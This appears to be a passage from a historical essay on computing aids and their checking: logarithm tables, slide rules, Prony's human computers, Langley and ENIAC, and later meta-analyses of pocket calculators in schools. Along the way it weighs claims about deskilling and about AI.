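The usual check was to compare two tables, which worked only if neither had been copied from the other. Sang found that Georg Vega's table of 1794, presented as a revision of Vlacq's, repeated all forty of the last-place errors and one of the misprints. Having two people compute the same entry was safer but could still fail. Two people working separately computed the same wrong position for the star χ Cephei, and a third who compared their work missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily became suspicious and recomputed the position, but he got the same wrong answer and noticed the error only when he went through the calculation again.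 Three or more human computers working under Gaspard de Prony, who directed the computing of the great French tables in the 1790s, also returned the same wrong number.

Wolfram's *Gauss on Vega's Thesaurus Logarithmorum Completus* describes how Carl Friedrich Gauss checked the trigonometric part of Vega's tables. The logarithm of an angle's sine equals the sum of the logarithms of its cosine and tangent. In a correctly rounded table, the entries should sometimes miss this equality by one in the last decimal place, but in Vega's they never did, a sign that some entries were wrong. Gauss recomputed a sample and estimated that 47,746 entries were inaccurate, all in the tenth decimal place.

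Babbage published a logarithm table in 1827. Roegel (2012) explains in *A reconstruction of Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)* that Babbage compiled it from existing tables, including those of Vlacq, Vega and François Callet, and improved on them. His proofreaders compared the proofs with several other tables and caught 32 errors in the last sheets before the printing plates were made, then eight more in the plates. A small table was easier to get right. Sang reports that nobody had found a mistake in the astronomer Jérôme Lalande's five-place table in seventy years of use.

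This checking took a lot of work, but navigators and other users didn't each have to repeat it. Once someone had found and published an error, every owner of the table could correct it in ink.

### The slide rule

A slide rule does the same addition with lengths. In 1620 Edmund Gunter marked a scale on which the distance from 1 to any number is proportional to the number's logarithm. The user added two distances with a pair of dividers. Around 1622 William Oughtred put two such scales side by side, so the user could add distances by sliding one scale along the other.

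To multiply 2.5 by 6, the user places the 1 of the upper scale above 2.5 on the lower one and reads the number below the upper 6. If the distance from 1 to 10 is 25 centimeters, 2.5 is 9.95 centimeters from the 1 and 6 is 19.45. The two distances add up to 29.40 centimeters, where the lower scale is marked 15.

A slide rule user doesn't have to interpolate from printed figures, look anything up backwards, or worry about misprinted entries, but the answer is less precise. On a scale of that size, misreading the position by a tenth of a millimeter changes the answer by about 0.1 percent, so the user gets roughly three figures. For 3.456 × 7.89 that means 27.3, where the four-figure table gave 27.27. Three figures were enough for much practical work, and according to the Whipple Museum, the slide rule was the most common calculating device for nearly three hundred years.

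The user also has to work out the size of the answer. A slide rule gives the digits 2, 7 and 3 for both 3.456 × 7.89 and 34.56 × 78.9, although the second product is about 2,730. With a table, the user gets the size from the whole-number part of the sum of the logarithms. With a slide rule, the user typically estimates the first product as 3.5 × 8, or 28, and so writes 27.3.

Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, thinks that the slide rule forced its users to keep track of orders of magnitude, and that this practice stopped when calculators replaced it. The first claim is right, since users had to know the size of the answer to place the decimal point, but it does not establish that the practice made them better at estimating. The evidence Engelhardt gives here comes from studies of calculators in schools, which found no harm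 where teachers deliberately kept up number sense but did not test slide-rule users.

There are also reasons to expect a modest effect. The estimate only had to settle the power of ten, so it would not catch a misreading of 27.3 as 29.3. Users could also place the decimal point without estimating, by counting the digits of the two numbers and noting which way the slide stuck out. And many users were engineers and scientists, who had other reasons to be good with rough figures. The slide rule probably gave its users regular practice at one kind of estimate, but claims that it gave a whole generation a feeling for numbers go well beyond the evidence.

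### Factor tables and the primes

Besides saving labor, tables gave mathematicians something to study. The best example is the factor table, which lists the prime numbers that divide each number, such as 7 and 13 for 91. A number with no factors other than 1 and itself is prime, so a factor table also shows which numbers are prime.

In 1770 the mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert published a factor table up to 102,000 and called on others to extend it to a million. Anton Felkel published one in 1776 that reached 408,000. Lambert had also pointed out that there was no proper theory of divisors and factoring. Bullynck (2010), in *Tables des diviseurs 1657–1817*, argues that the essays mathematicians wrote in response helped to create number theory as a subject around 1800.

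One question such a table can answer is how quickly the primes thin out. Counting them gives the second column here:

| N | Primes below N | N divided by that count | Legendre's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 5.95 | 172 |
| 10,000 | 1,229 | 8.14 | 1,231 |
| 100,000 | 9,592 | 10.43 | 9,588 |

The third column is the average gap between primes. Each time N grows tenfold, the gap increases by about 2.2 or 2.3, close to the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.303. A quantity that grows by equal steps when N is multiplied by equal factors behaves like a logarithm. In the late 1700s Adrien-Marie Legendre conjectured from such counts that the number of primes below N is about N/(C ln N + D), and in 1808 he settled on C = 1 and D = −1.08366, which give the last column. Gauss had apparently reached the same conclusion some years earlier, as a young man. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean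 de la Vallée Poussin proved the main statement, now called the prime number theorem, about a century later.

Buzzard credits the tables behind the conjecture to Felkel and Vega jointly and dates them to 1776 and 1777. Legendre needed a table of this kind, but it may not have been Felkel's. *A reconstruction of Felkel's tables of primes and factors (1776)* (Roegel, 2012) treats the 1776 table as Felkel's own and quotes a nineteenth-century expert who called it "practically useless" because it was so rare and so confusingly arranged. A separate list of primes up to 400,000 had already come out in 1772, and Vega later took up Lambert's project without extending it.

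Errors mattered less in tables of primes than in navigation tables. A navigator depended on the few entries he looked up, whereas a handful of composite numbers listed as primes would hardly change a count of 9,592. The greater danger was reading too much into a pattern that held only as far as the table went. Legendre's formula had the right form, but his constant, D, depended on the range he could count. The best value of D approaches −1 as N grows without limit, which Legendre could not have learned from a table up to 400,000.

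## Calculating machines and human computers

For the great French tables of the 1790s, the engineer Gaspard de Prony found a way to give most of the computing to people who only had to add and subtract. Later employers of human computers (people paid to calculate by a fixed procedure) often organized the work in a similar way. After 1945 electronic computers took over this arithmetic, and the word "computer" came to mean the machine.

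### Prony's three groups

Revolutionary France planned to divide the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, which required new trigonometric tables. In 1793 the government gave the job to Prony, who ran the land registry. Prony later wrote that he had come across Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker repeats one small operation, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

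De Prony split the staff into three groups, as he recounts in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*. Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some basic numbers. Seven or eight calculators who knew calculus used the formulas to work out starting values, which they wrote at the top of blank sheets. The third and largest group filled in the sheets by adding and subtracting, and the calculators checked the completed sheets. Two teams did all the computing separately so that their results could be compared.

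Prony's figures for the size of the staff grew from 60 or 80 in 1801 to between 150 and 200 in 1832. The payrolls suggest no more than 20 or 25 at a time, and in 1795 Lalande counted fifteen, who produced 600 results a day. Probably only a few members of the third group were hairdressers whom the Revolution had put out of work, though popular accounts describe the whole group that way. One member, Louis Saget, asked for a raise in September 1795. He said he computed 200 logarithms a day, which meant about a thousand additions and subtractions, and earned 2,600 francs while others got 3,400. Prony gave him 3,000.

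They finished the main tables around 1796, in 17 large volumes, but the government never printed them in full.

### The method of differences

Prony's third group needed only addition and subtraction because it used the method of differences. With the formula x² + x + 41, for example, the first difference is the amount by which each value exceeds the one before, and the second difference is the amount by which each first difference exceeds the one before.

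| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The second difference is always 2, because going from x to x + 1 adds 2x + 2 to the value, and that amount grows by 2 at each step. To get the next value, a worker adds 2 to the last first difference, 8, to make 10, and then adds 10 to 61 to make 71. The formula gives the same answer, since 25 + 5 + 41 = 71, but the worker needs neither the formula nor any multiplication.

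Logarithms don't have a constant difference of any order, but over a short stretch they come close. To six places, the logarithms of 100 to 104 rise by 0.004321, 0.004279, 0.004237 and 0.004196, and these steps shrink by 0.000042, 0.000042 and 0.000041. Treating the second difference as constant therefore makes the results drift slowly from the true values. Prony's calculators dealt with this by using differences of higher order, carrying extra decimals and supplying fresh starting values at intervals. The hard decisions were all in those starting values, so the people who filled in the sheets didn't need to know what a logarithm was.

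A slip in this kind of work carries into every later value. If a worker adds 8 to 53 and writes 62, the next two values come out as 72 and 84 instead of 71 and 83, although every later addition is correct. The differences expose the slip, as they can expose a misprint in a logarithm table. The second differences of the finished column are 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2, and the 3 and the 1 show where the slip happened. Someone who has the formula can also compute the last value directly, get 83, and know that the sheet is wrong. Both checks are much quicker than redoing the sheet.

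The work was also routine enough for a machine. In the 1820s, Babbage designed the Difference Engine to do the third group's job and print the resulting tables. It had a column of number wheels for the value and one for each order of difference. Turning the handle added each difference to the number above it in order, as a worker would add 2 to 8 and then 10 to 61. Babbage never completed a full-sized engine.

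Like the third group, the engine would have carried out only the transformation stage. Mathematicians still had to choose the formula and decide how far to trust each set of differences. Engelhardt compares a student who directs an AI agent today with the planners who directed human computers, since both have to break up a problem and design the checks. The comparison is fair, but checking was easier for Prony's planners because they had fixed every step before the work began and knew what a correct sheet would look like, whereas an AI agent chooses many of the steps itself.

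### Computing offices

By the late nineteenth century, human computers worked in astronomy, statistics and gun testing. The astronomer Maria Mitchell computed for the US Coast Survey in the late 1860s, as Light (1999) notes in *When Computers Were Women*. In the twentieth century, many human computers had a desk calculator, a machine about the size of a typewriter. To multiply 346 by 23 on a typical one, the operator entered 346, had the machine add it three times, shifted the carriage one place and had it add 346 twice more. This gave 1,038 + 6,920 = 7,958. Later models repeated the additions automatically, and some could take square roots. The operator still had to decide what to enter and write the result in the right place on a worksheet.

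The office most like Prony's was the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. It was opened in 1938 by the Works Progress Administration, an American agency that created jobs during the Depression. It had 450 human computers and 12 mathematicians, according to MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*. In *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration*, the historian David Alan Grier (1998) explains that earlier offices had mostly hired well-educated assistants who could work independently. The New York office instead mass-produced calculations with unskilled labor.

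Grier described the staff in an interview for Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005). Some didn't grasp negative numbers and most didn't understand division, so the managers set up separate groups for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and a tiny one for long division. The mathematicians in charge had advanced degrees but little hope of a job in mathematics during the Depression, because they were women, Jewish, Black or disabled. The technical director, Gertrude Blanch, had worked as a clerk for 14 years before earning a doctorate at Cornell.

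According to the NSA, the US intelligence agency, the planning staff reduced each problem to simple arithmetic, one group did the computing, and another looked for errors. In 1940 about half of the computers still used pencil and paper, according to a Christian Science Monitor review of Grier's history of human computing. The review also describes the "zero checks" of Mary Clem, who had only a high-school education and worked at a statistical laboratory in Iowa. A zero check is a sum that must equal zero if the work is right. For example, 3, 5 and 10 have an average of 6, and their differences from it, −3, −1 and +4, must add up to 0.

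The Tables Project completed 28 volumes in ten years, which showed that people with almost no mathematics could produce reliable tables if others planned and checked the work. But the people who did the sums learned little about the problems they were helping to solve. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they did calculations for the atomic bomb project during the war without knowing what the results were for.

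### The computers at Langley

The Langley laboratory in Virginia hired human computers. It belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) reports that Langley's first computing pool, in 1935, consisted of five women, and that the laboratory had trained about 400 by 1946. Most had at least a bachelor's degree, and many had been schoolteachers.

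The women who worked as computers read air pressures from photographs of wind-tunnel instruments, ran the calculations with slide rules and desk machines, and plotted the results. Someone checked the work before it went back to the engineers, who used it to plan the next test. Engineers had once done all this themselves. In 1942 a visitor from an aircraft company reported that the engineers admitted the women worked "more rapidly and accurately than they would".

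The computers were well paid for women at the time, but poorly paid for their qualifications. A junior computer started at $1,440 a year and a chief computer earned up to $3,200. Rowena Becker, who joined in 1942, had earned $550 as a teacher in North Carolina. But Langley often hired men with similar qualifications to be junior engineers, who started at $2,600. The computers were graded "subprofessional", although Smithsonian magazine's *“Hidden Figures” and Human Computers* (2018) stresses how much judgment they needed to smooth the data, fill gaps between readings and organize a long calculation.

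In the 1940s Langley also began to hire Black women with degrees and put them in a separate section, the West Area Computers. They did the same work as the white computers but had to use separate bathrooms and cafeteria tables. Miriam Mann, who had a chemistry degree, still had to take a chemistry course before starting, because Langley required all its Black computers to take one.

### Was it a promotion?

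In *Applied mathematics has met the machine before* (2026), the applied mathematician Denys Dutykh uses this history to argue that mathematicians should welcome AI. He accepts that the electronic computer destroyed the human computers' jobs, but writes that "the same people took the higher jobs which it created". In his account, applied mathematics moved up from doing arithmetic to designing methods, and the crisis "was, in fact, a promotion". His examples are the programmers of ENIAC, Dorothy Vaughan's group at Langley and Katherine Johnson.

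Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, for the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. During the Second World War the laboratory recruited about 200 women as human computers to calculate firing tables, which told gunners how to aim. Kathleen McNulty, one of them, recalled working out a shell's position for every tenth of a second of its flight. Each step took about fifteen multiplications and a square root, so a one-minute flight required about 9,000 multiplications. Every four lines, the women checked their work with Simpson's rule, a formula for the area under a curve. Calculating a single trajectory took between twenty minutes and several days, depending on the equipment.

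In 1945 the Army chose six of these women to program ENIAC. Herman Goldstine, the officer who oversaw the project, told Light that he had picked six of the best computers. The women remembered a less orderly selection in the accounts Fritz collects in *The Women of ENIAC*. Lila Todd recalled that the Army asked her and seven other supervisors to each name someone they could spare, and barred the supervisors themselves from applying. Betty Jean Jennings, the second alternate, got in because one woman didn't want to give up a nice apartment and the first alternate was on vacation.

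The new job was harder than the old one. ENIAC had no programming manual yet, so the six learned how it worked by studying wiring diagrams and questioning the engineers. Jennings said they could trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube. To test their program for calculating a shell's path, two of them calculated one by hand in exactly the steps ENIAC would follow. The night before the public demonstration in February 1946, the program kept calculating after the shell should have hit the ground. Betty Snyder worked out the cause overnight and fixed it by changing one switch. Light concludes that it would be hard to argue that mechanization deskilled these women.

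The six original ENIAC programmers made up only 3 percent of the roughly 200 wartime computers. Other women programmed ENIAC later, and Fritz had earlier named 23 with some connection to the machine. Even if all 23 had been wartime computers, they would have been only about one in nine. Todd and the other supervisors had expected to move to ENIAC when the war ended, but the Army sent them back to its laboratory in Maryland. Todd joined the ENIAC staff in 1951 and stayed with the laboratory until 1979. Ruth Rauschenberger calculated bombing tables until 1950, when she left to raise a family. Of the original six, Snyder had the longest career in computing. She wrote software for UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, helped to standardize programming languages, and retired in 1983.

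Most of the others can't have lost their jobs to ENIAC, because it came into use only as the war ended. They weren't promoted because of it either. The government dropped most of its wartime research projects after Japan surrendered. In the few that continued, existing staff and returning servicemen took the small number of mathematical jobs, according to a 1948 US Labor Department report that Light quotes. Women with mathematical training mostly went back to teaching or office work.

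Langley is a better test, because human computers worked there into the 1970s and had time to adapt. The laboratory acquired its first electronic computer in 1947 and set up a group under Sara Bullock to program it. McLennan and Gainer report that other human computers took on programming, but don't give a number. Some found that programming didn't advance their careers. Christine Darden arrived in 1967 with programming experience from college, went five years without a promotion, and moved to sonic boom research, where she became an engineer.

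Dutykh's best-known example is also uncertain. He writes that Vaughan, who led the West Area Computers, taught her group the programming language FORTRAN before "the machine" reached Langley, but he cites no source. The Schools' Observatory's *Dorothy Vaughan* also credits her with teaching her staff to program. NASA's biography, by *Hidden Figures* author Margot Lee Shetterly, calls Vaughan an expert FORTRAN programmer and says that "many" former West Computers joined the new computing division with her.

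The order that closed the unit on 5 May 1958, reproduced in Thompson (1958), *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson*, reassigned ten women. Only Vaughan went to the Analytical Computing Branch, while the other nine went to wind tunnels and other research branches. The memo doesn't disprove the usual story, since others may have transferred earlier or later and the nine may have written programs in their new branches. But it does show that the group did not move into electronic computing together. Vaughan, who had run her section for nearly a decade, gained skills but lost her rank. She sought another management post at Langley and never got one.

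Katherine Johnson's rise had little to do with the electronic computer. She joined the West Computers in 1953, and within weeks Langley assigned her to its Flight Research Division, where she worked with engineers and later calculated trajectories for the first American space flights. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962, he asked that Johnson recompute the trajectory that the new IBM machine had produced. "So I checked it and it was correct," she recalled in an interview that Guest (2025) quotes in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*. This was the most laborious kind of check because it meant redoing the work. Johnson could do it because she had years of practice at calculations that people would soon stop doing by hand.

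Dutykh is therefore right about applied mathematics, which gained better problems and many new jobs, but mostly wrong about "the same people". Only a minority of the human computers seem to have moved into those jobs, at least in the ENIAC case, where there are numbers. Their old occupation disappeared within about a generation. IBM began selling its Model 701 computer in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all large-scale calculation.

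The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest takes the opposite view to Dutykh's. Guest classes the abacus as an enhancement of human thinking and the calculator as a neutral replacement, but the digital computer as a harmful displacement that deskilled the human computers. This reasonably describes what happened to the occupation, which vanished along with the practice that trained people for it, but it doesn't fit the ENIAC programmers, who became more skilled. Guest even quotes a historian who judged that women's work with codebreaking machines in wartime Britain was not deskilled drudgery.

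### Who got the credit

Guest also argues that the electronic computer helped erase these women from history. ENIAC's publicity supports this. The War Department's press releases named three men as mainly responsible for the machine and left out its programmers. The *New York Times* reported that ENIAC took 15 seconds to solve a problem that would have taken a trained man several weeks. Light points out that this ignored the time the women spent setting up the problem, and that most of the "trained men" such a machine replaced were women. The Army cropped the women out of a photograph of ENIAC that it used in a recruitment advertisement.

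People who were at the ENIAC demonstration disagreed about who had prepared its problems. Goldstine later wrote that he and his wife Adele, who wrote ENIAC's operating manual, had prepared them, with some help on the simpler ones from "John Holberton and his girls". Jennings remembered that she and Snyder had programmed the main problem, the shell trajectory, and Light accepts their account.

The machine can't be the whole explanation, however, because human computers had gone without credit before it arrived. Langley's reports probably left out its computers' names as a rule, although McLennan and Gainer found several computers who coauthored research reports with engineers. Smithsonian magazine therefore goes too far in saying that the names never appeared. Employers had classed computing as clerical work, and at first they classed programming the same way. Programming later gained status,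 but by then it had become a man's job, so its best rewards went largely to people other than the early programmers who had been promoted into it.

### The 1955 computation

What the discipline gained is easiest to see in a calculation at the Los Alamos laboratory, which Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1955. Mary Tsingou programmed it for the laboratory's computer, MANIAC. The model was a row of equal masses joined by springs. An ideal spring pulls in proportion to its stretch, and these springs had a small extra pull proportional to the square of the stretch. If a mass has a spring stretched by r on its right and one stretched by l on its left, then in suitable units its acceleration is

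(r − l) + α(r² − l²),

where α is a small number. The program worked this out for each mass, moved all the masses slightly, and repeated the process thousands of times.

With ideal springs, a row that starts vibrating in one simple pattern keeps to that pattern forever. The scientists expected the extra term to spread the energy gradually over all possible patterns, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. Instead, the energy moved among a few patterns and then almost all of it returned to the first. In 1965 Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal explained this with waves that can pass through one another and keep their shape, which they named solitons. The computer run led mathematicians to a large new theory of equations like the one Zabusky and Kruskal used. That equation dated from 1895, so Dutykh is a little generous in saying that a whole branch of pure mathematics was born from the run.

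One run had 32 masses and about 30,000 steps, which makes nearly a million updates. If each update took ten operations and each person did a thousand operations a day, which is Saget's figure, a hundred human computers would have needed about a hundred days. A large computing office could have managed that, but it would have been a lot of work for a question whose answer everyone thought they knew. The question became worth asking once arithmetic took much less work, though people still chose the model and recognized that the result was strange.

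The report thanked Tsingou for programming and running the calculations, but did not list her as an author. Physicists called the puzzle it described the Fermi–Pasta–Ulam problem for about half a century.

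## Pocket calculators in schools

In 1977 the Scottish Central Committee on Mathematics explained why pocket calculators alarmed teachers when log tables and slide rules never had. Pupils needed a fair amount of arithmetic before they could use the older tools. The committee gave the example of multiplying 7 by 9. With a logarithm table, this takes three lookups and an addition, and the child still has to work out whether the answer is 6.3, 63 or 630, so it is easier to remember that 7 × 9 = 63. But a calculator gives 63 to a child who has never learned a multiplication table. The committee's paper appears in *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977), the Mathematics Council of the Alberta Teachers' Association's collection for teachers.

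### From $350 to $8

Pocket calculators first went on sale in Japan in 1970, and Hewlett-Packard's HP-35, a scientific model, followed in 1972. They cost hundreds of dollars at first, but by 1976 some models sold for as little as $8, according to *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* (Everill, 2025). Frank Wang, who later ran a textbook company, recalled that when he was in second grade, his father paid $350 for an HP-35 out of a professor's salary of $15,000 and let him use it only to check his homework. His account appears in *Groping and Hoping for a Consensus on Calculator Use* (1999), an issue of a debate periodical from the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics.

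In Scotland the simplest calculators cost £6 to £10 in 1977. The Scottish committee thought that most senior pupils might own one by the time its paper appeared, and that books would soon cost schools more than calculators. Schools could still decide what happened in lessons, but they could not control whether pupils owned calculators. In 1976 an administrator in Princeton's school district had warned against ignoring the question when "the kid has them anyway".

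### What teachers hoped and feared

In December 1974, Chicago-area teachers attended a symposium on calculators in the classroom. Rockwell International sponsored it, and the organizers handed out the company's calculators to the audience, but the speakers were more balanced than one might expect. George Immerzeel, who had taught with calculators for over ten years, thought it would be silly to spend much time teaching children to divide a five-digit number by a three-digit one, but equally silly not to teach them to divide by a two-digit number. He had once asked fifth-graders to tear up paper for a minute, then work out how long the class would need to tear a piece for everyone in Iowa. Using a calculator let them concentrate on setting up the problem.

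The psychologist Joy Rogers reminded the audience of language laboratories. Fifteen years earlier, Rogers said, they had been so fashionable that the words alone could win a federal grant, but now the signs outside them were mildewed. Rogers thought calculators would disappoint in the same way if schools locked them in a closet between lessons.

The only experiment presented that day had used mechanical calculators with junior high pupils whose grades averaged C or lower. The calculator group learned more than the control group in one school quarter and less in the next, when the machines kept jamming. Jack Kavanagh, who reported the experiment, was "certain" that electronic calculators would do better, but admitted that this was intuition. Max Bell, the moderator, hoped to tell parents that calculators would not rot their children's minds, but suspected that he would need more research to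 support the claim.

Newspapers reported blunter views. Voinea and colleagues quote a 1975 article in which teachers feared children would be unable to count if the batteries ran out. A Texas teacher said in 1977 that pupils' "skills may deteriorate". Science teachers in Chicago welcomed calculators because they let pupils who were weak at arithmetic get on with the science. A teacher in Cincinnati found that calculators motivated pupils, but did not want the devices in classrooms before junior high school.

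The Cincinnati teacher's position was common. Much of the argument, which lasted for decades, was about when pupils should start using calculators. When the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics surveyed its readers in 1999, no respondent wanted to ban calculators from schools altogether. Of the 180 who gave a starting point, 69 wanted no restriction at any age and 38 would have waited until after grade 8.

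The Scottish committee was unusually precise about which sums pupils should still be able to do without a calculator. It said it would be "quite disastrous" if pupils couldn't answer 5 + 7 and 8 × 6 from memory, and extremely disappointing if they couldn't do 17 + 15 and 23 + 48 in their heads. But it said it would not matter if a whole generation had only a general idea of how to work out 27.48 × 133.72 without a machine.

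The committee also reasoned that calculator mistakes tend to be large, so a user can catch many of them with a rough estimate. Anyone would use a machine for 19.35 × 21.77, but a numerate person knows beforehand that the answer is near 400. The committee therefore wanted schools to teach more mental arithmetic, including questions with no single right answer, such as "About how much is 53.1 × 32.7?" Pupils using slide rules had needed rough estimates to place the decimal point, but calculators removed that need, so teachers would have to ask for estimates.

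### Syllabuses and examinations

Within a decade, official bodies came to support calculators in schools. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (1981) reports that in April 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended that mathematics programs take full advantage of calculators and computers "at all grade levels". The Canadian province of Alberta published guidelines for grades 1 to 12 in 1981. Britain's Cockcroft Report of 1982 encouraged the use of calculators in primary and secondary schools.

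Classrooms changed more slowly. *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986) reports that Alberta's schools had done "not much" with their guidelines. Teachers wanted to know when to allow calculators and what pupils should learn first, and they wanted answers they could defend to parents. Everill describes parents who no longer recognized their children's homework, and a dispute that became partisan in America, where Republicans mostly favored basic skills.

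By 1999 many American college-entrance tests required a graphing calculator, which can also plot equations. In British Columbia, up to 15 percent of the final provincial mathematics examination could depend on one. But in California, a 1998 draft of the state's mathematics framework recommended no calculators in class before grade 6, and the state did not allow them on its tests through grade 11. In England, Elizabeth Truss, an education minister, warned in 2012 that children were using calculators "too much, too soon".

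Sam Altman's guess that schools "changed what we tested for" is therefore about half right. Some examiners wrote new questions for pupils with calculators, while others kept the old questions and banned the device. Either way, it took them ten or twenty years, during which the calculator's ability to do primary-school arithmetic hardly changed.

### How to combine dozens of studies

Meanwhile, researchers did the work that Bell had asked for. In a typical trial, some classes used calculators in their mathematics lessons and others did not, and all the pupils took the same tests before and after. Roberts reviewed 34 of these studies in *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980). Calculators helped with computation, especially when pupils could also use them in the test, but the studies showed little sign that they helped pupils understand concepts.

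Some early reviewers counted the studies for and against. This method counts a trial with 30 pupils as much as one with 1,000, and a tiny gain as much as a large one. A meta-analysis instead converts every result to a common scale, usually the effect size, which is the measure used in the Indian abacus trial, and then averages the results.

Suppose pupils with calculators average 63 on a test, pupils without them average 60, and the standard deviation (the spread of the scores) is 15. The effect size is (63 − 60) / 15 = 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the median pupil in the calculator group does better than about 58 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

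To combine studies, the reviewer gives more weight to the larger ones. If trials with 50, 200 and 50 pupils find effects of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the average weighted by size is

(50 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.1 − 50 × 0.1) / 300 = 0.1.

The reviewer often has to work out the effect sizes too, because, as Coe (2002) complained, original reports of educational research seldom give them.

### What the meta-analyses found

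The first meta-analysis of research on calculators was a doctoral dissertation at the University of Tennessee, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984). It took 529 effects from 79 reports on pupils from kindergarten to grade 12. Hembree published the results with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. The studies dated from 1969 to 1982. Most covered grades 3 to 9, and few covered the first years of school.

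Hembree separated tests in which the calculator group could use calculators from tests in which it could not. The second kind matters more for deskilling because it measures what pupils who have used calculators can do without them.

| Pupils' ability | Tested without calculators | Tested with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No effect | Better at computation and problem solving |
| Average | Better at both, except in grade 4, where computation was worse | Better at both |
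| High | No effect | No effect on computation, moderately better at problem solving |

Some of the results in the right-hand column are unsurprising, since people with calculators get more sums right. Pupils also got better at problem solving even though they still had to choose the operations themselves, probably because slips in arithmetic no longer spoiled a correct method. Calculators made no significant difference to conceptual knowledge. At every grade and ability level, pupils who used calculators liked mathematics more and thought better of their own ability.

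Later reviews mostly agree. Smith's 1997 meta-analysis of 24 newer studies found gains in computation and problem solving and no harm to pencil-and-paper skills. Unlike Hembree's, it also found a gain in conceptual knowledge. Voinea and colleagues summarize four meta-analyses: Hembree and Dessart's, two by Aimee Ellington from 2003 and 2006, and one from 2010 that also covered computers. The average effects were small to moderate and largely positive. Pupils who learned with calculators but took tests without them showed very little gain and no loss.

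### The exception in grade 4

The one bad result in Hembree's abstract is that sustained use of calculators in grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten, "appears to damage students' basic skills". This finding is for average pupils tested without calculators.

Supporters of calculators have tended to leave out the grade 4 exception. "The Research Backs Calculators", an article by Dessart, Charleen DeRidder and Ellington for the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, cites a version of the analysis enlarged to 88 studies but doesn't mention grade 4. Voinea and colleagues report "no evidence of global skill erosion across grades or ability levels", which is true of the averages but gives readers no reason to expect an exception.

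A bad result in one grade could be chance, since Hembree made many comparisons. But the result is plausible, because children of this age are still memorizing multiplication facts and learning the written methods that depend on them, so a calculator can replace the practice they need most.

An experiment at Vanderbilt University supports this explanation. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had elementary pupils spend a class period on multiplication problems, with or without a calculator, and then tested them. Education Week (2008) reports that the calculator made no difference to pupils who already knew some multiplication, but that those who struggled with it did worse after using one. In Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), Rittle-Johnson advised that children should first learn to calculate answers themselves, after which calculators are fine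 even for basic facts. The experiment covered only one class period, so it can't show lasting damage, but it suggests that what pupils already know matters more than their grade level.

A large Australian project complicates the advice to wait. The three-year project involved 80 teachers and gave 1,000 primary pupils calculators before they learned the standard written methods, so that they could explore how numbers behave. These pupils did better overall than a control group from the same schools on a wide range of questions, including place value, negative numbers and mental computation. The results probably differ from those at Vanderbilt largely because the Australian teachers planned their lessons around the calculator, while the Vanderbilt pupils used it to get through a set of exercises.

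### Lessons and tests built around the tool

Voinea and colleagues draw from the meta-analyses two conditions that affected how much calculators helped. Calculators helped most when teachers used them for exploration or with specially designed materials, and least when pupils used them only for drill or to check answers. They also helped more when pupils could use them in tests as well as in lessons.

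The Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* describes one such lesson at an elementary school in Santa Ana, California. Groups of pupils got an imaginary $25 to spend at a restaurant. They used calculators to total the bill with tax and tip, adding a soda or giving up a sundae to fit the budget. When one group spent $24.78, the teacher made the pupils think about the size of the numbers by asking how much change they would get, and whether it would be as much as a dollar, or 50 cents.

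The evidence for special lessons is limited because pupils who had both calculators and new materials may have gained from the materials. A trial that compares them with pupils who had neither can't separate the two effects. British reviewers nevertheless gave similar advice. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* says that calculators help rather than hinder if teachers also teach mental methods. According to Tes, the underlying review concluded that primary pupils should not use calculators every day, while secondary pupils should have more frequent, unrestricted access.

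### What the trials could have missed

Many of the trials were short and small. *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities*, for example, lasted 25 days and had 175 pupils. The researchers assigned six whole classes rather than individual pupils, so one unusually good teacher could have shifted the result. Hembree's 529 effects are weaker evidence than 529 separate trials would be, because each report supplied nearly seven on average, often from the same children.

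It was also hard to keep calculators away from the control group. In *The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement*, a trial with sixth-graders, ten control pupils admitted using one at home. Excluding these pupils did not change the trial's result, but such use makes the two groups more alike and can hide both harm and benefit.

A more serious problem is that the pupils in Hembree's studies used calculators alongside traditional teaching, so both groups still learned to add, multiply and divide on paper. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a school stopped teaching these methods. The computer scientist Anthony Ralston proposed doing so in 1999. He wanted schools to use calculators from kindergarten on, teach mental arithmetic for all one- and two-digit sums, and not try to make children proficient with pencil and paper.

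Trials of this design also can't detect harm that affects all pupils. If calculators lead examiners to expect less written working, then pupils with and without calculators both get less practice at it, and comparing them shows no difference. This is close to what the British mathematician Anthony Gardiner thought had happened after the Cockcroft Report. In an email quoted in the 1999 debate, Gardiner, who had marked thousands of competition papers, described a collapse of arithmetical fluency within ten years, even among the best students. He also thought that pupils had become unable to solve two-step problems because teachers and examiners had learned to accept answers without working.

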